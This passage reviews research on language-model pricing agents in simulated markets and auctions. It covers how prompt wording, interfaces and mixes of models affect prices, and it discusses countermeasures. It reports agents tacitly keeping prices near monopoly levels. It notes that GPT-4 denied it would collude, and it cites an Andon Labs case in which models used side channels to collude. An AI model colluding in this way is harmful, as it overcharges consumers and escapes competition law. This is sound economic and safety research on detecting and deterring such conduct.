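With either prompt, pairs of agents charged more than the competitive price. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. Prices were significantly higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra sentence gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when Fish and colleagues asked them whether undercutting usually sells more.

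A February 2026 repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt produced an average price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72. A much more capable model therefore still charged well above the competitive price.

The prompt's wording also affects prices in another model, but the price level differs. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

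Fish and colleagues also added a statement to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars 1.7 times as often. This was a mild test, because even fairly impatient sellers can sustain the monopoly price in this market, and the prompt did not specify how strongly to discount later profit.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions where two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

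### Why agents avoid price cuts

The agents' plans suggest that they keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But those 239 were only about 0.3% of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, and a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices.

Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether such sentences change prices. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose its price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights could itself have affected prices, but it cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

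It is less clear that the agents would punish a price cut. With the profit prompt, an agent's next price was about 0.01 lower for every 0.10 its rival had cut. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider these responses consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

However, the average response is too weak to deter a large price cut. A seller that cuts from the monopoly price to 1.66 for one period gains about 0.07, while its rival's later price reductions, at the rate measured for the profit prompt, would cost it only about 0.03. The agents might react more strongly to a sudden large cut, but Fish and colleagues did not test this by forcing one, although researchers have done so with Q-learners. Their evidence that agents expect retaliation is therefore stronger than their evidence that agents would retaliate.

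### A harder market

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which high prices should be harder to sustain. Two sellers offer identical products, so the cheaper seller gets all 1,000 customers, or they split them if their prices are equal. Each unit costs 0.10, and no customer pays more than 0.36. If both charge 0.36, either can nearly double its profit by charging 0.013 less, the smallest step on the price grid. The competitive prices are the three lowest on the grid, from 0.10 to 0.126.

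As a benchmark, they paired each of seven standard learning algorithms with every other, and with itself, for ten million periods. Prices became competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried. The exception was PPO against an algorithm that forecasts its rival's price and sets its own in response. Prices also became competitive in 5 of the 7 pairings with UCB. On a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the price ceiling, prices ended at 0.93 between two UCB agents and at 0.25 between UCB and PPO.

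Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods to converge, while pairs that used the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price converged within 10,000.

### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues then gave the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, two different kinds of interface:

- A **raw-history agent** posts one price every period and sees a full record of recent periods, including its rival's prices. This closely follows the design of Fish and colleagues.
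- A **summary agent** sees how each of its own prices has performed, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it issues a probability for each price on the grid, and a program draws the actual prices from these probabilities. This requires far fewer calls to the model.

Two raw-history agents kept prices high even in this market, leaving consumers 15% of the surplus. Two summary agents moved to the competitive region, leaving consumers 95%. The summary agent that updated every 50 periods had much the same profit-focused instructions as the raw-history agent, so the prompt alone does not explain the difference.

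Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with differentiated products and changed one feature of the agent at a time to see which affected prices. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent issued probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price index, and doing both lowered it further. With every feature of the 50-period summary agent in place, the index was 0.13. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

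The agents' notes changed in the same way. Agents given raw histories and visible rival prices discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes, whether they issued one price or a distribution, compared with 3–6% for agents given summaries and no rival prices. Agents that could not see rival prices mostly searched for prices at which their product would sell.

### Language models against standard algorithms

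Sellers have a reason to adopt summary agents even though these agents don't keep prices high. Over 2,000 periods, the 25-period version earned 71–72% of total profit against each of four standard algorithms, mainly by charging less than rivals that were still experimenting with high prices. Consumers kept 72–84% of the surplus.

Bichler and colleagues imitated this behaviour with a simple rule that stays close to the previous distribution of prices, favours prices that recently earned well, and rarely tries higher ones. When the rule replaced the language model, its final prices differed from the model's by 0.02 on average, a smaller difference than for any alternative they tried. So the model's advantage here does not require sophisticated reasoning about the rival.

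A raw-history agent adapts to its rival. One such agent played against a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a period without a sale. The agent matched the program's price from period 3. Both sold in every period, so the program kept raising its price, and both prices reached the ceiling in period 21. The agent did worse against coin betting, a fast algorithm that calculates what every price would have earned. The algorithm priced slightly below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit, until the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

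### Setting a high price and undercutting it

When Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that updated every period, one often held a high price while the other sold just below it, a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest.

When both agents could see each other's prices, the raw-history agent stayed at the ceiling of 0.36 for the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price about two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step otherwise, which gave it 66% of the profit. When the summary agent could not see its rival's price, it inferred from its own sales that high prices still worked. The raw-history agent now periodically cut its price to win back customers, then raised it to a high level again. The average market price fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive region, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit.

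Therefore, neither hiding a rival's price nor adding sellers guarantees competition, although hiding the price did lower prices when both agents had the same interface. Markets with three raw-history agents ended at an average of 0.26, while those with four stayed at the ceiling from period 74 onwards. Three-seller markets that mixed the two kinds of agent became competitive or nearly so.

Each of these markets was run only once, for 300 periods, so the results are examples of possible outcomes and don't measure how often they occur. The agent that took most of the profit also differed between models. In a market where two agents saw different forms of history, one took 86% of the profit with Gemini 3 Flash, while the other took 96% when both used GPT-5.6 Terra with moderate reasoning.

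### Unequal patience and information

Sellers also differ in their goals and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins with a model in which both sellers play grim trigger, but each has only some probability of noticing the other's price cut. In the two-price market used earlier, undercutting earns 14 instead of 10, and competition earns 6. A seller will keep its price high if its discount factor is at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the probability that its rival notices a cut. The threshold is 1/2 if the rival always notices and 2/3 if it notices half the time. Both sellers must meet their thresholds, so one impatient seller is enough to end cooperation.

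The experiments used the same differentiated market that Fish and colleagues used, with agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and impatient agents had 0. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A price index of 1 means the monopoly price.

| Pairing | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 1.80 | 0.73 |
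| **Patient and impatient** | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| **One cannot see its rival's prices** | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| **Two impatient agents** | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| **Larger and smaller model** | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| **Language model and fixed Q-learner** | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| **Language model and learning Q-learner** | 1.58 | 0.24 |

Prices were lower when the agents differed in patience or in information, as the theoretical model predicts. But the model also predicts that a patient seller and an impatient one will charge the competitive price, and the agents charged about 10% more than that. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent kept its price at about 1.65 and the impatient agent at about 1.60, although a price of 1.55 would have given the impatient agent more profit in that period.

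Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learners to incompatible ways of signalling, but the cause may simply be that the Q-learners faced a new partner. They had trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner, and such agents also lose most of their high prices when they meet an unfamiliar Q-learner. The experiment does not separate the effect of a different algorithm from that of a new partner.

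They also report that collusion weakens with more sellers, since agents charged 11% above the competitive price with four sellers and 3% with five. These percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, however. With the same demand formula, that price falls as sellers join, and the monopoly price rises:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
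| **2** | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| **3** | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| **4** | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| **5** | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Prices therefore reached the full monopoly level with three agents and were still about 15% above the competitive level with five. They fell with four and five agents, but the original percentages make the drop look larger than it was.

In a check with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, compared with 2.00 when one was impatient and 2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. All three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the differences between agents made the sellers better off by lowering prices. At 2.31, the sellers earn only slightly more than in competition, while at 2.00 they earn almost the full monopoly profit. Keppo and colleagues take the lower prices as further evidence that differences weaken collusion,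 but the higher profits mean that this result also needs a different reading.

### Who leads and who profits

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets in which four sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

| Market | Profit index | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
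|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| **Four Gemini** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| **Four GPT** | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| **One of each** | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In most runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, so GPT's low profit was not a sign of competition. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most mixed markets.

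Gemini usually led prices. It opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50. After about 30 periods, both rarely changed their prices, while DeepSeek and GPT kept adjusting theirs. Because Gemini started high and soon stopped lowering its price, markets with two Gemini sellers and either two Claude or two DeepSeek sellers tended to settle at high prices. But Gemini earned less than its partners in both kinds of market. Against DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. Because of this small difference, each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller, by over a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

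In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

Other experiments fit this pattern. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit prompt with one given the undercutting prompt, the first charged more but earned less. In Keppo and colleagues' test of unequal information, the better-informed seller charged 1.55 in the run they describe, just below its rival's 1.60. The seller an investigator identifies as having raised prices may therefore be the one that gained least.

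Lee's results are also evidence against punishment as the main explanation. After period 30, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time after a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18%. In four runs, four Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much by cutting its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00.

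Keppo and colleagues suggest that a mixture of algorithms protects consumers. In Lee's experiment, the average profit index was lower in mixed markets (0.31) than in single-model markets (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. The outcome depended on which models were present, although most of the effects of particular combinations could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons. The clearest exception was the market with one of each model, which was less collusive than the average single-model market.

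### Countermeasures

Telling agents not to collude has had inconsistent results. In one test by Keppo and colleagues, the instruction lowered the average price of two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, far below the competitive price of 1.47. At 1.04, each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would choose to give this instruction. When one agent could not see its rival's prices, the instruction lowered the average from 2.09 to 1.44, close to the competitive level. Each condition had only five runs.

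Garra compared three measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents:

- **A warning in the prompt** lowered prices but did not bring them down to the competitive level.
- **Expected damages**, deducted from the sellers' profits, brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level. They also removed the significant difference between the two prompts.
- **A third seller that priced at random** had the strongest effect. Both prompts then led to prices below the equilibrium for a market with such a seller.

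The expected-damages rule is based on Joseph Harrington's theory of cartel enforcement. In that theory, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A regulator applying such a rule would need to estimate the competitive price, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real market. The random seller is also hard to copy, because a real firm would have to bear the cost of pricing at random.

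A study by Bracale Syrnikov and others, which Lee summarises, likewise found that an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the prompt did not. Its agents chose quantities instead of prices and could collude by dividing two products between them. The agents in each pair came from the same company or from two different ones, and the study included 90 runs for each set of rules.

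Platforms could instead give pricing agents delayed or summarised market data, as Bichler and colleagues suggest. This measure has limits, because in their mixed markets an agent that saw only summarised data could still profit from a rival's high price without seeing it. Asking a model about its intentions is no safeguard either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

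### From simulations to real markets

Some firms already use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Slow learning is no longer much of an obstacle, because 300 periods take less than two weeks if prices change every hour. But Keppo and colleagues note that these systems are too new for there to be large-scale public data on their effects.

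The simulated markets leave out much that could disrupt high prices. Costs and product ranges stay the same, usually no new seller enters, and customers don't search or wait for discounts. In most of the experiments, agents see every rival's exact price. Small random changes in demand did not prevent high prices in Fish and colleagues' tests, but real markets are more uncertain than that.

The evidence shows that language-model sellers can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but it does not support a forecast of how much prices will rise in a particular industry. Similar designs have produced near-monopoly prices with one model and roughly competitive prices with another, and changing the prompt or data feed can shift prices by a similar amount. Most of the experiments also used small, inexpensive or outdated models. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as whether prices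 are higher when sellers can see their rivals' prices, are more likely to hold in other settings than the price levels are.

Collusion could also be easier in real markets, where agents may be able to message competitors. In these experiments, agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.
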